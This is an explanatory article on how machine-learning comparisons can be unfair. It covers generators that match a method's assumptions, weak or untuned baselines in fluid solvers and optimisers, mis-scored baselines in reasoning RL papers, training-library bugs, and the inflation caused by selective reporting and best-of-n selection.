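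### Is a matching generator a fair first test?

Many researchers would say it is reasonable to start with a generator that satisfies their method's assumptions. If the method fails even then, there is a fault in its logic or code, and only this kind of generator can reveal it. In many fields, simulation is also the only way to compare a method's answer with the truth.

Zhang and colleagues' method is designed to separate features that affect only who gets the treatment from features that affect the outcome, and to use only the latter for prediction. They tested it on a dataset built from exactly these groups of features, in which the outcome was a weighted sum and the treatment effect was 10 for everyone. They described the experiment as a sanity check in a very simple setting. The new method had an error of 0.237, compared with 0.257 for CFRW.

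This result shows that the method works where it should, but not that it is better elsewhere, or even that it is a good choice for this dataset. An ordinary linear regression with one term for the treatment has exactly the same form as this generator. A rough calculation suggests that with the same 630 training examples, its error would typically be about 0.1, less than half that of either neural network.

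The same limit applies to well-known benchmarks. *Rethinking Bivariate Causal Discovery Through the Lens of Exchangeability* (Brogueira and Figueiredo, 2025) reports that several standard sets of simulated cause-effect pairs were generated under particular assumptions, such as additive or multiplicative noise. Researchers usually use these sets to check whether a method works under those assumptions, not how well it works in general.

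Every generator favours some methods over others. Friedrich and Friede (2024), in *On the role of benchmarking data sets and simulations*, point out that a simulation has infinitely many possible settings and any study covers a tiny part of them, which makes the choice highly subjective. Fitting a flexible model to real data and using it as the generator doesn't remove the bias. Curth and van der Schaar expect such a benchmark to favour the methods that most resemble the generating model.

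A generator that matches the method's assumptions is therefore fair if the claim is limited to cases where those assumptions hold. Results on IHDP with the altered formula can support the claim that the method is more accurate when the effect is simpler than the outcomes. Claiming that it is more accurate in general requires evidence from generators that don't share its assumptions.

### How to detect an advantage built into the data

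The easiest check is to run a trivial baseline, a method too simple to solve the problem as intended. If it does as well as the leading methods, their scores are not evidence that they solve the problem as intended. Reisach and colleagues recommend that every simulation study in causal discovery report varsortability and the score of sortnregress or a similar method. They also describe a competition on climate data in which ordinary regression beat specialised causal discovery algorithms, because the size of a coefficient in the raw data indicated whether a causal link existed. For a dataset from *make_classification*, suitable trivial baselines would be a linear classifier and a classifier that uses only the few features with the largest variance.

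A trivial baseline can detect only the regularity it was designed to exploit. For example, sorting variables by variance performs exactly at chance on standardised chains, even though correlations that rise along each chain still reveal its direction.

When researchers suspect a regularity, they can remove it and run both methods again. Standardising did this for variance, and converting the features did it for the ACIC data. Suppose the new method in the running example leads by 1.5 points on the original data, but by only 0.2 points after the researchers put all the features on the same scale. Most of its lead then depended on the features' scales. Whether that counts against the method depends on whether real users would have features with meaningful scales.

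Researchers can also look for conditions in which their method should lose. Curth and van der Schaar suggest identifying the property of the data that matters most to the method and varying it from the most favourable value to the least. For a direct method like causal forest, this would mean starting with a simple treatment effect and gradually making it more complicated. The method's lead should shrink until it falls behind the baseline. If it still wins where the researchers expected it to lose, the gain probably comes from something other than the idea they propose, such as a badly tuned baseline.

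Another check is to use generators that other people wrote for other purposes, ideally people with no stake in either method. Brogueira and Figueiredo ran nine methods on several existing sets of simulated pairs of variables and on the Tübingen collection, which has 108 real pairs with known answers, such as the altitude and temperature of cities. Each method had to decide which variable in a pair causes the other, so guessing would be right about half the time. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of the methods, with the real pairs in the first column of scores and simulated sets in the other three.

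| Method | Tübingen (real) | CE-Multi | CE-Net | CE-Gauss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IGCI | 65.1 | 92.3 | 55.3 | 44.7 |
| bQCD | 70.0 | 50.3 | 84.0 | 55.3 |
| RECI | 70.2 | 88.0 | 55.7 | 67.7 |
| LiNGAM | 49.2 | 40.3 | 61.3 | 36.3 |

The developers of IGCI could use CE-Multi to report a lead of 42.0 points over bQCD, while the developers of bQCD could use CE-Net to report a lead of 28.7 points over IGCI. Both reports would be accurate. On the real pairs bQCD is 4.9 points ahead, but with only 108 pairs each score has a standard error of more than 4 points, so even the order of the two is uncertain. Testing on all three simulated sets would at least have shown both teams that their advantage depended on the generator. (To avoid selection, they should report every set they try.)

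### Comparing simulated data with real data

The most direct test of a generator is whether methods perform on its data as they do on real data. Brogueira and Figueiredo compared each method's accuracy on a simulated set with its accuracy on the Tübingen pairs. Averaged over the nine methods, the difference was 18.4 points for CE-Multi, 9.5 for CE-Gauss, 8.8 for CE-Net and 7.4 for CE-Cha, which includes some of the real pairs.

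They then built a generator to match the real pairs more closely. It combines several types of function with several distributions for the unobserved influences, and they weighted the combinations so that the nine methods would score about the same as on the real pairs. The average difference between simulated and real scores fell to 2.6 points. They acknowledge that this figure is circular, because they used the same nine methods to choose the weights and to judge the result. So they left out one method at a time, chose the weights using the other eight, and measured the difference for the one left out. On this fairer test the average difference was 5.2 points, still smaller than for any of the older sets.

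As a further check, the researchers trained a neural network only on their simulated pairs and tested it on the real Tübingen pairs. It got 67.0% right on average, compared with 73.3% for a similar network that another team had trained on the Tübingen pairs. This suggests that the simulated pairs share some of the structure of the real ones, but the evidence isn't fully independent because the researchers had used this network's results to choose one of the settings in their weighting procedure.

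The simulated and real data can also differ despite similar scores. The Tübingen collection includes categorical and multidimensional variables, which the new generator never produces. The collection is also small, at 108 pairs, so some of the patterns the generator reproduces may be due to chance. A method that relies on a feature of the data that none of the nine methods uses could still perform very differently on the two kinds of data.

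The check is much easier for a classification method like the one in the running example, because real classification datasets include the correct labels. Friedrich and Friede encourage statisticians to test methods on many real datasets as well as on simulated ones. Papers on statistical methods usually add only a single real example to a large simulation study. If the new method beats the baseline on the modified simulated data but not on a varied collection of real datasets, the modification probably suits the new method unusually well.

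## Was the baseline strong, tuned and correctly run?

A comparison can unfairly favor the new method even when both methods use the same data. The researchers may have chosen a weak baseline when a better one was available, left a good one on poor settings, or made a mistake in its code or scoring.

If the baseline in the running example is a weak method, the 3.0-point claim is true but unimportant. A new method that scores 92.0% isn't an advance if another existing method already reaches 93% on the same data. If the baseline was poorly tuned or run incorrectly, its score of 89.0% is too low. In published work, each of these faults has been large enough to account for most or all of a reported gain.

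### Weak baselines for fluid equations

Some of the most thorough evidence on weak baselines comes from computational physics. Partial differential equations describe how quantities such as a fluid's velocity and pressure change over space and time. A standard solver approximates the solution by dividing space into grid cells and time into short steps. Many researchers have trained neural networks to produce similar solutions faster. They often train the network on a standard solver's output and then compare the network's speed with that same solver's.

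McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, tried to find every article that used machine learning to solve a fluid-related equation and compared the method's speed, or a stand-in such as the number of grid cells, with that of a standard solver. They found 82 articles published by April 2023. Of these, 76 claimed that machine learning outperformed the standard solver, 4 reported that it did worse, and 2 reported similar or mixed results.

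McGreivy and Hakim judged the claims in 76 articles by two rules: compare the methods at equal accuracy or equal runtime, and use a solver that is efficient for the equation in question. They concluded that 60 articles (79%) used a weak baseline, 14 used a strong one and 2 were doubtful. They rated 42 articles as breaking the first rule and 25 as breaking the second, including 7 that broke both. When they were unsure about a rule, they usually counted it as satisfied. The articles with strong baselines tended to report smaller improvements.

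The equal-accuracy rule matters because any standard solver can run faster if its user accepts a less accurate answer. Suppose a solver for a two-dimensional flow uses a grid of 256 by 256 cells. A grid of 64 by 64 has 16 times fewer cells to update, and the larger cells usually allow time steps four times as long, so the solver does about 64 times less work. Comparing a less accurate neural network with the fine-grid solver therefore overstates the network's speed advantage, because the solver could also run faster at lower accuracy.

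This happened with the Fourier neural operator, the most cited method in the review. Its developers reported that it was up to 1,000 times faster than traditional solvers. They had compared the network, which took 0.005 seconds, with a solver on a 256-by-256 grid, which took 2.2 seconds. McGreivy and Hakim then matched the network's accuracy with a different standard solver on a grid of only 7 by 7 cells. The network, running on a graphics processor, was only 7 times faster than this solver running on a laptop.

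A comparison at equal accuracy can still break the rule that the baseline should be an efficient solver. One article reported that a neural network solved Poisson's equation, which gives the pressure in many flow simulations, up to 12 times faster than two iterative solvers. Iterative solvers start from a guess and improve it step by step, but for small problems a direct solver, which calculates the answer in one pass, is more efficient. When McGreivy and Hakim used a direct solver as the baseline, the network was 35 to 500 times slower.

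They repeated ten comparisons in this way, and the stronger baseline beat the machine-learning method in seven. DeepONet, another well-known network, had been 24 times faster than the original baseline but was 10 times slower than the stronger one. A fourth method, reported to be 40 to 80 times faster than its baseline, was slightly slower than a more suitable solver. Its developers had reached the same conclusion in a later paper, so this result doesn't depend on outsiders' choice of code.

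The ten repeats are not a random sample. McGreivy and Hakim mainly chose highly cited articles about one- and two-dimensional problems with simple shapes, where standard solvers do especially well, and all ten were among the 60 they had rated as weak. The repeats show how large the error can be, but we can't infer that 70% of all such claims would reverse. The ratings also rest on two people's judgement. They e-mailed every article's authors and received 15 replies about 23 articles. Seven replies expressed agreement, six expressed disagreement and two added information, and McGreivy and Hakim changed seven table entries as a result. Their review covers only fluid-related equations with known starting and boundary conditions, so the rate may differ in other areas of simulation.

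Even a fair speed comparison leaves out the time needed to generate the training data and train the network. McGreivy and Hakim recommend reporting how many times someone must use the network before it saves time overall:

uses needed = (time to generate data + time to train)/(solver's time per use × (1 − 1/speedup))

If generating the data and training the network take 100 hours in total, the solver takes one second per problem, and the network is 7 times faster, the network saves time only after 420,000 problems.

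When the claim is about accuracy instead of speed, the equal-accuracy rule becomes a requirement to compare the methods' accuracy using the same amount of computation. If the new method in the running example is a network ten times larger than the baseline, the researchers should also try a larger version of the baseline. They can apply the efficient-solver rule by running several established classifiers on the modified data and using the best as the baseline.

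### Comparisons that authors left out

Weak baselines inflate positive results, and a field looks even more successful if researchers don't report negative ones. McGreivy and Hakim looked for signs of such underreporting in a separate sample of 232 abstracts that described experimental results. Of these, 220 included only positive results, 12 included both positive and negative results, and none included only negative results.

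They also compared the 76 articles that claimed to outperform a standard solver with a sample of 60 articles on physics-informed neural networks, which learn to satisfy the equation itself and are usually much slower than standard solvers. The researchers behind these 60 articles had generated their own reference solutions with a standard solver, so they must have noticed how much faster it was. The abstract stated the method's efficiency relative to standard solvers in 61 of the 76 articles (80%) and 5 of the 60 (8%).

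This contrast is less informative than it looks, because McGreivy and Hakim admitted articles to the first group only if they compared speed. The second group had no such requirement, and only 7 of its 60 articles compared speed at all. Of those 7, 5 (71%) put the comparison in the abstract, close to the first group's 80%. The other 53 articles are stronger evidence of biased reporting, because they left out an unfavourable comparison that their authors could easily have made. Some of those authors may have thought it unnecessary to repeat something their readers already knew. McGreivy and Hakim say they have evidence of biased reporting but not proof.

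They also found more direct signs in individual articles. Some authors gave the runtime for some equations but not others, or featured only the most successful equation. In three articles, the abstract gave the result against a weaker baseline than the one in the main text.

### How much accuracy tuning can add

Researchers can handicap even a strong baseline by tuning the new method and leaving the baseline on its default settings. How much this favors the new method depends on how much accuracy varies between settings and how many settings the researchers try.

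Suppose the true accuracies of randomly chosen settings follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 point. The probability that all of *n* settings fall below some accuracy *v* is the probability that one does, multiplied by itself *n* times:

P(best of *n* ≤ *v*) = P(one setting ≤ *v*)^*n*

The chance that all of 50 independent settings fall below an accuracy *v* is one half when each has a 98.6% chance of falling below it. In a normal distribution, that point is 2.2 standard deviations above the average. If the standard deviation is one point, the best of 50 settings is typically about 2.2 points more accurate than an average one.

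| Settings tried | Average advantage of the best over an average setting |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 5 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 50 | 2.2 |
| 200 | 2.7 |

If the researchers in the running example tried 50 settings for the new method and one average setting for the baseline, tuning alone would explain 2.2 of the 3.0 points. If they tried 10 settings for the baseline instead, tuning would explain 0.7 points.

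The tuned model is more accurate and will remain so on new data. Its test score is unbiased as long as the researchers chose the settings on a validation set and not on the test set. The comparison is still unfair because the baseline would also have improved with the same amount of tuning.

These figures assume that the researchers can tell which setting is best. With 200 validation examples, and settings that disagree on 10% of them, chance would often make a worse setting look better, and the true gain from 50 trials would fall from 2.2 points to about 1.2. With 10,000 validation examples, almost all of the gain remains, so a large simulated validation set makes tuning more effective for both methods.

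The accuracies of real settings don't follow a normal distribution exactly. Accuracy has a ceiling, and many search ranges include some very bad settings, so the benefit of extra trials usually levels off sooner than in the table. Default settings are often better than an average setting, because developers have already done some tuning. Researchers therefore have to measure the effect on their own problem.

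### Giving both methods the same tuning budget

Even when both methods get the same number of tuning trials, the winner can depend on that number. In *Show Your Work*, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019) tried 50 random settings each for logistic regression and a neural network that sorted film reviews into five grades of sentiment. Logistic regression had the higher expected accuracy with fewer than about 10 trials, but the neural network overtook it with more, which a single score for each method would not have shown.

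They therefore recommend a curve that shows the expected accuracy of the best setting for each number of trials, up to the number run. Researchers can calculate it from the validation scores they already have. The calculation is the same as the one for 50 settings, except that the recorded scores replace the normal distribution.

For example, suppose four trials scored 86%, 88%, 89% and 91%. If we draw two scores at random from these four, allowing repeats, the better one is 91% with probability 7/16, 89% with probability 5/16, 88% with probability 3/16 and 86% with probability 1/16. The expected best of two trials is 89.5%, compared with 88.5% for a single trial.

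In *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) proved that this estimate is biased and tends to be too low. In the example, some of the draws pick the same trial twice, which a real search would be unlikely to do. Averaging over the six pairs of different trials gives 89.8%. Tang and colleagues derived an unbiased alternative, but in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021) found that biased estimates led to the fewest wrong conclusions about which of two models was better. A biased estimate can be more useful if it varies less from one search to the next. Readers learn more from a curve drawn with either estimate than from a single score from an unknown number of trials.

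Giving both methods the same number of trials isn't clearly fair when one takes longer to train. Suppose a trial takes one minute for the baseline and ten minutes for the new method. With 50 trials each, the new method would get ten times as much computing time. With 50 minutes each, the baseline would get 50 trials and the new method only 5. According to the table above, the baseline would gain a further 1.1 points from the extra tuning.

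Dodge and colleagues plotted accuracy against time for three ways of representing words in a sentiment classifier. The simplest was best for time budgets under 2 hours. Adding features from a larger pretrained network was best between about 6 hours and a day, and retraining that network as well was best with 10 days. An earlier study had concluded that retraining was the worse choice, but they could reproduce that conclusion only for the middle range of budgets.

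Methods also differ in how many hyperparameters they have. If each hyperparameter can take three values, a method with two has 9 possible combinations and a method with eight has 6,561. Fifty trials can cover all of the first set but less than 1% of the second. If a user can run only 50 trials, the difficulty of tuning the second method is a real disadvantage that the comparison should include, but 50 trials are too few to show which method can reach the highest accuracy. A curve of accuracy against number of trials shows both, provided it extends far enough.

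Even matching curves can leave out some of the tuning. Developers have usually adjusted a new method by hand for months before the recorded search begins, and they choose the range of settings to search knowing what worked. They can reduce this advantage by developing the method on one set of simulated datasets and running the comparison on others from a generator that nobody used during development.

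### Retuning a standard optimiser

A study of optimisers, the procedures that adjust a neural network's weights during training, shows how much of a reported advantage can disappear with proper tuning. AdamW has long been the standard optimiser for training language models, and developers of newer optimisers have claimed that theirs train models 1.4 to 2 times as fast.

In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) started from a training recipe that several developers of new optimizers had used for AdamW. For a model with 100 million parameters, changing only the learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast, a speedup as large as most of those claimed for the new optimizers.

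They then tuned AdamW and ten other optimisers by the same procedure. They changed one hyperparameter at a time, tried every value on a list, and kept a new value if it reduced the prediction error on held-out text by more than a small threshold. They repeated this until no change helped. This search was too slow for larger models, so they worked out which settings needed to change with model size and amount of data, and used a formula to predict those settings for the largest models. When they ran the full search for AdamW at the largest size, the predicted settings did almost as well as the best ones it found.

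Wen and colleagues measured each optimiser's speed by calculating how much more text AdamW would need to reach the same error. No optimiser was more than 1.4 times as fast as the tuned AdamW. The speedup of the best ones shrank as models grew, to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters, and at that size they no longer improved average scores on other language tests. The developers of Soap, one of the few groups that had tuned AdamW separately, had reported a speedup of 1.4 times, the closest to what Wen and colleagues measured.

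Some earlier researchers gave every optimiser the same settings, which is unfair because the best settings differ between optimisers. Weight decay, a setting that keeps a network's weights small, works best at about 0.1 for AdamW and 0.6 for a similar optimiser called Lion. Using 0.1 for both would favour AdamW. Wen and colleagues also found that doubling the best learning rate for Soap removed its advantage over a slower optimiser.

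Their study tuned AdamW and the new methods with the same careful search, so poor tuning of AdamW can't explain the advantages that remain. But the study doesn't settle which optimiser is best. Its largest model had 1.2 billion parameters, and changing one setting at a time can miss a better combination. Another team compared many of the same optimisers and ranked them differently, probably because it mostly used much smaller batches of data and tuned the larger models less.

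In 2019 the developers of LAMB, an optimiser for very large batches, reported that it outperformed Adam, the predecessor of AdamW. *A Large Batch Optimizer Reality Check* (2021) retuned Adam and exceeded LAMB's reported results. Two differences in the code probably also contributed to Adam's improvement.

### Understated starting scores

A strong, well-tuned baseline can still score too low if researchers test it badly. In research on reinforcement learning for language models, the baseline is often the same model before the extra training. In 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely discussed papers that claimed to improve models' reasoning through reinforcement learning. In most of them, the reported baseline scores were well below those in the model developers' own reports or in standardised tests such as those by Hochlehnert and colleagues. In several cases, the baseline,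 when tested properly, scored higher than the trained model.

They suggest that a model can lose points if it solves a problem but writes the answer in a form the scoring program can't read. Its score can also fall if the researchers cut off its answers too early, use an unsuitable setting for the randomness of its word choice, or leave out worked examples that show the expected format. Reinforcement learning may then raise the score mainly by teaching the model to answer in the right form, which a better prompt could achieve without training.

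*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), one of the seven papers, reports a surprisingly large gain from training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards. The model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points from rewarding correct answers. Before training, the model scored 49.4% in the paper's test, but Hochlehnert and colleagues had measured about 64%. If the trained model's 70.8% is right, the gain from random rewards over that higher baseline is 6 or 7 points.

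That conclusion depends on whether the testing problem affected both scores. A better test might have raised the trained model's score by 15 points too, which would leave the gain unchanged. Chandak and colleagues compared published numbers and didn't retest the trained models, so they showed that the reported gains were uncertain but didn't measure the true gains. They asked researchers to release their trained models and individual answers, which would let others score both models the same way.

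Later experiments by the teams they criticised give a partial answer. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, by the Spurious Rewards team, reported that an irrelevant prompt improved the untrained model's MATH-500 score by 19.4% over the default prompt. If this figure is in percentage points, like the team's other reported gains, changing the prompt raised the score nearly as much as training with random rewards did.

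In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of rewarding format from the effect of rewarding correctness. Rewarding correct answers raised a small model's MATH-500 score from 36.0% to 73.6%. Rewarding any answer that the scoring program could read, right or wrong, still raised it to about 65%. More than three quarters of the gain therefore didn't depend on rewarding correctness. For a larger model that started at 51.0%, training on one example raised the score to 79.2%, while including that example in the prompt raised it to 75.4%.

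Wang and colleagues also had another language model judge whether each response contained the right answer, regardless of layout. Its scores nearly matched those of the ordinary grading program both before and after training, so the program had not been missing correct answers from the small model. Up to about 40% of the small model's responses ended in repetition, which may have kept it from reaching an answer. Training that fixes this makes the model more useful, even if its reasoning is no better.

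Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, compared rewarding a model for being confident with rewarding it only for correct format, using six models and five tests. The confidence reward did better in 25 of the 30 comparisons, though often only slightly. For one model on MATH-500, accuracy rose from 83.4% to 87.3% with the format reward and to 88.2% with the confidence reward. Only 0.9 points of the confidence reward's 4.8-point gain over the starting model were therefore beyond what the format reward achieved.

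Researchers still disagree about why random rewards help. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes three explanations: a side effect of the training algorithm that strengthens the model's existing tendencies, test problems that the model had already seen, and the strength of the starting model. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, while a Llama model could complete 3.8%. In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that many of the surprising results appear only when the model is already good at the task, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning also works on harder tasks. The criticism therefore applies to particular claims and doesn't show that reinforcement learning fails to improve reasoning.

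### Bugs that weakened a shared baseline

A software bug can lower a baseline's score in many papers at once. A standard way to train a language model to solve maths problems is to use supervised fine-tuning first, in which the model imitates worked solutions, and then reinforcement learning. From 2025, several groups proposed mixing the two and reported better results than with the standard sequence.

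Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, found two bugs in software used for the fine-tuning baseline. The more harmful one was in DeepSpeed, a widely used training library. To save memory, a program can process a batch of examples in small pieces, add up the weight changes computed from each piece, and then update the model. With one memory-saving option turned on, DeepSpeed used only the first piece and dropped the rest without warning.

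The other bug gave some words too much influence. Suppose one piece of a batch has 100 words with an average error of 2, and another has 900 words with an average error of 1. The average over all 1,000 words is 1.1, but the software would average the two averages and get 1.5. Each word in the short piece would therefore count nine times as much as each word in the long one.

Limozin and colleagues fixed the bugs separately and together, and trained the model three times in each case. They also trained it with verl, an independent program that had neither bug. The table gives average scores on five maths tests and one test of general knowledge.

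| Fine-tuning software | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original, with both bugs | 48.3% |
| Averaging bug fixed | 49.1% |
| DeepSpeed bug fixed | 53.4% |
| Both fixed | 54.0% |
| Independent program | 53.8% |

The bugs lowered the baseline's score by 5.7 points, nearly twice the gap in the running example. The mixed methods avoided the DeepSpeed bug because they ran on verl, so the error favoured them. At least one group had copied its baseline scores from an earlier paper, so the faulty result spread without anyone rerunning the faulty code.

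With correct software, the standard sequence averaged 57.0% on six maths tests, while the best published score for a mixed method was 53.2%. The sequence still led, at 55.6%, when Limozin and colleagues cut the reinforcement learning to a tenth of its length. This shorter version used less computing than either of the two mixed methods for which they estimated computing use. On three tests outside maths, one mixed method still scored higher than the standard sequence, 62.5% against 59.9%.

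That method's baseline was poorly tuned rather than affected by a bug. The method's developers had run it with a learning rate ten times lower than other groups used, and with a larger batch. Limozin and colleagues got 48.3% from the baseline with those settings and 53.8% with the usual ones. The correction reduced the method's lead over fine-tuning alone from 7.6 points to 2.1.

Their own comparison has weaknesses too. They reran only two of the five mixed methods, with one training run each, and took the other scores from the original papers. One of the reruns averaged 46.3%, below its published 50.1%, so their setup may not have suited that method. But the standard sequence also beat the published scores, so the result for this model is fairly secure. They report a much larger lead of 22.2 points for a Llama model, but the published scores in that comparison were obtained with a different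 prompt format. A mixed method might also still improve a correctly fine-tuned model, since nobody had tried that.

### Finding a mistake before it matters

Reproducing a published score would not have revealed these bugs, because anyone who ran the baseline with the same faulty software would have got the same low score and taken the match as confirmation. Limozin and colleagues confirmed their fixes by comparing the software with an independently written program.

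Baseline scores can also match when the researchers have tested the wrong model. *Outside the Purview of the Reward* (2026) describes a comparison that used a copy of the starting model saved one pass through the data too early. Nearly all the baseline scores matched, and only the file's recorded location revealed the mistake. After the correction, the gain from reinforcement learning on a competition maths test fell from 40.0 points to 1.5. On a test of general knowledge, a loss of 0.8 points became a gain of 9.5, so the mistake had not always favoured the new method.

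Simulated data allow a further check, because researchers can build a problem on which they know how well the baseline should perform. Suppose they draw two equally common classes from normal distributions with the same spread and place the centres 2.8 standard deviations apart. The highest possible accuracy is then 91.9%, and logistic regression with enough training data should come very close to it. If their implementation gets only 87% on a large test set, something is wrong with the code, the settings or the scoring, and they can fix it before comparing the baseline with the new method.

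## How large a gain can selection and reporting create?

Even when both methods run correctly on the same data, researchers can create a gain by trying several versions of the comparison and reporting the one that favors their method. With 200 test examples, picking the highest-scoring of 20 equally good models can add about 3.0 points, which is the entire gap in the running example. Choosing which datasets and rival methods to report can also create an advantage, and a larger test set would not remove it.

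### A method invented to have no advantage

In *Pitfalls and Potentials in Simulation Studies*, Pawel, Kook and Reeve (2023) invented a prediction method they expected to be no better than existing ones, then made it look superior. Their method, the adaptive importance elastic net (AINET), modifies the elastic net, a regression that shrinks its coefficients towards zero. AINET shrinks a variable's coefficient less if that variable is important in a random forest, a combination of many decision trees.

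Before the main simulation, they registered a plan, which is a published, time-stamped description of what they would do. The task was to predict a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a patient has a disease. They defined 128 simulated scenarios that differed in the number of training examples (100 to 5,000), the number of variables, the correlation between variables and the rarity of the outcome. In every repetition, they would generate a new training set and 10,000 test observations. Based on a pilot run, they expected 2,000 repetitions per scenario to make the results precise enough.

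The main measure was the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, coded as 1 or 0. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event occurs and 0.64 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. The comparison methods were logistic regression, the ordinary elastic net, a random forest and the adaptive elastic net, which takes its weights from a preliminary regression.

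As expected, AINET performed virtually the same as the ordinary elastic net in the registered comparison, and no better than logistic regression. The adaptive elastic net was the only method it beat in every scenario that Pawel and colleagues plotted.

### How three changes made it look better

They then changed the study step by step. In the registered generator, every variable affected the outcome through a weighted sum. They added versions in which only a few variables mattered and one effect was nonlinear. AINET now beat logistic regression when the training data contained few cases of the rare outcome per variable.

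AINET was still at most slightly better than the ordinary elastic net, so the researchers dropped the elastic net from the comparison. They could justify this by saying that the remaining competing methods included one simpler than AINET, one more flexible and one about as flexible. Finally, they reported only the scenarios with few cases per variable. They could excuse this by citing a journal's demand for brevity or by saying that AINET was designed for such data.

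The large test sets did not protect against selective reporting. Each average rests on 20 million predictions (2,000 repetitions of 10,000 observations), so chance has little effect on it. AINET really did beat logistic regression in some of the altered scenarios, and anyone who repeated those scenarios with new random numbers should get the same result. That result doesn't show that AINET also won in the unreported scenarios or against the omitted elastic net. Pawel and colleagues had widened the confidence intervals to allow for comparing AINET with several rivals in one scenario, but that adjustment doesn't cover the versions of the study that researchers try and discard.

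Suppose two methods are equally accurate on average over ten generators, but the gap between them varies across generators with a standard deviation of 2 points. If researchers report only the five generators that most favor the new method, it will lead by about 1.5 points on average, however precisely they measure each gap.

### Choices at every stage of a study

Simulations make this kind of selection easy because researchers can repeat them under new conditions with almost no effort. Pawel and colleagues list 20 questionable practices, which the table summarizes by stage.

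| Stage | Questionable practices |
|---|---|
| Design | Leaving the aim, generator, methods, quantities to estimate, measures of success or handling of failed runs vague; not justifying the number of simulations |
| Execution | Changing any of these, or the random seed, to get a desired result; tuning some methods and not others |
| Reporting | Finding reasons for a choice afterwards; reporting only favourable results; omitting the uncertainty; giving too little code or detail for others to repeat the study |

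Many of these steps are also part of ordinary research. Changing the generator is a good way to find out when a method works, and it misleads readers mainly when researchers report only the version they liked.

Decisions about failed runs can matter as much as the choice of generator. Suppose a method scores 92% on nine tenths of the datasets but crashes on the hardest tenth, where it would have scored 70%. Leaving out the crashes raises its average from 89.8% to 92.0%. Choosing the number of simulations after seeing results can also create a false difference. If researchers compare two equally good methods in up to ten equal batches of simulations, test all the results so far at the 5% level after each batch, and stop at the first significant difference, they will find one about 19% of the time.

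Whether a method beats its baseline can depend on which of several defensible measures an author chooses. Intharah and colleagues compared SMOTE with no resampling on 106 datasets, using six learning methods on each. SMOTE won 83.5% of the 636 comparisons by G-mean, which combines the accuracies on the two classes. It won 49.7% by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a model ranks a random example of the rare class above a random example of the other. It won 34.3% by a third measure, which penalises false alarms more heavily.

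Four data generators, three measures, two sets of competing methods and two rules for failed runs combine into 48 versions of a study, and an author needs only one that favors the new method.

Pawel and colleagues stress that researchers rarely make such choices with intent to deceive. People tend to interpret ambiguous evidence in their own favour and find reasons for what they hoped to see, and journals prefer new methods that outperform existing ones. Researchers are also likely to look harder for faults in a simulation when their method loses than when it wins, though the faults they find may be real.

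### Reporting the best of several runs

The gain from selecting among training runs is easier to calculate. If a method's scores follow a normal distribution, the best of ten runs is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. With the standard deviation of 1.5 points assumed earlier, that is 2.3 points. If the researchers in the running example trained their method ten times and reported only the best run, selection would account for about 2.3 points of their 3.0-point gain. If they also tested each run on a separate set of 200 examples, the scores would have a standard deviation of 2.4 points, and the best would be about 3.7 points too high.

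Testing every run on 10,000 examples would not remove the 2.3 points. The best run may have produced a model that really is more accurate, but other people who train the method will get an average run. Researchers can make "train ten times and keep the model with the best validation score" part of their method, as long as they give the baseline ten runs too.

Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, measured the effect of picking the best random seed on 1,965 real datasets. For random forests, it raised the average AUC by 0.012 with 5 seeds, 0.016 with 10, 0.021 with 25, 0.024 with 50 and 0.026 with 100. These figures are almost exactly what the normal distribution predicts for a standard deviation of about 0.0105. For logistic regression the gain was zero, because it produces the same model whatever the seed. (Another experiment in the same paper gives a gain of 0.045 for ten seeds,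 so the pattern is more certain than the size.)

### Choosing a model on the test set

Researchers can also train many different models, score them all on the test set and report the best score. Suppose 20 models all have a true accuracy of 92%. On 200 test examples, each score has a standard error of 1.9 percentage points, and the best of 20 independent scores is on average 1.87 standard errors above the true accuracy. Selection can therefore inflate the reported accuracy by up to about 3.6 points on average.

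If the models make many of the same errors, it adds less, because only the examples on which they disagree can separate them. If any two of the models disagree on a fraction *d* of *n* examples, the gap between two equally accurate models has a variance of *d*/*n*, and each model contributes half of it. This gives:

average gain from choosing the best ≈ *c* × √(*d*/(2*n*))

Here *c* is the average number of standard deviations by which the best of *k* scores exceeds the mean (1.16 for 5 models, 1.87 for 20 and 2.51 for 100). The table gives the gain in percentage points.

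| Models tried | 200 examples, independent errors | 200 examples, 10% disagreement | 200 examples, 5% disagreement | 10,000 examples, 10% disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| 20 | 3.6 | 3.0 | 2.1 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 4.8 | 4.0 | 2.8 | 0.6 |

The normal approximation slightly overstates the larger gains, because accuracy can't exceed 100%. But selection could easily produce the result in the running example. If 20 models made independent errors and each had a true accuracy of 89%, no better than the baseline, there would be about a 90% chance that at least one got 184 or more of the 200 examples right.

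*Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a guide for applied researchers, contains a very similar example. It compares 50 candidate models with true accuracies of about 86% on one test set of 200 examples. The best-scoring model gets 92.0% on that set and 86.0% on 200 examples not used to choose it. The formula gives an average gain of 5.5 points for 50 models with independent errors, so a drop of 6 points is not unusual.

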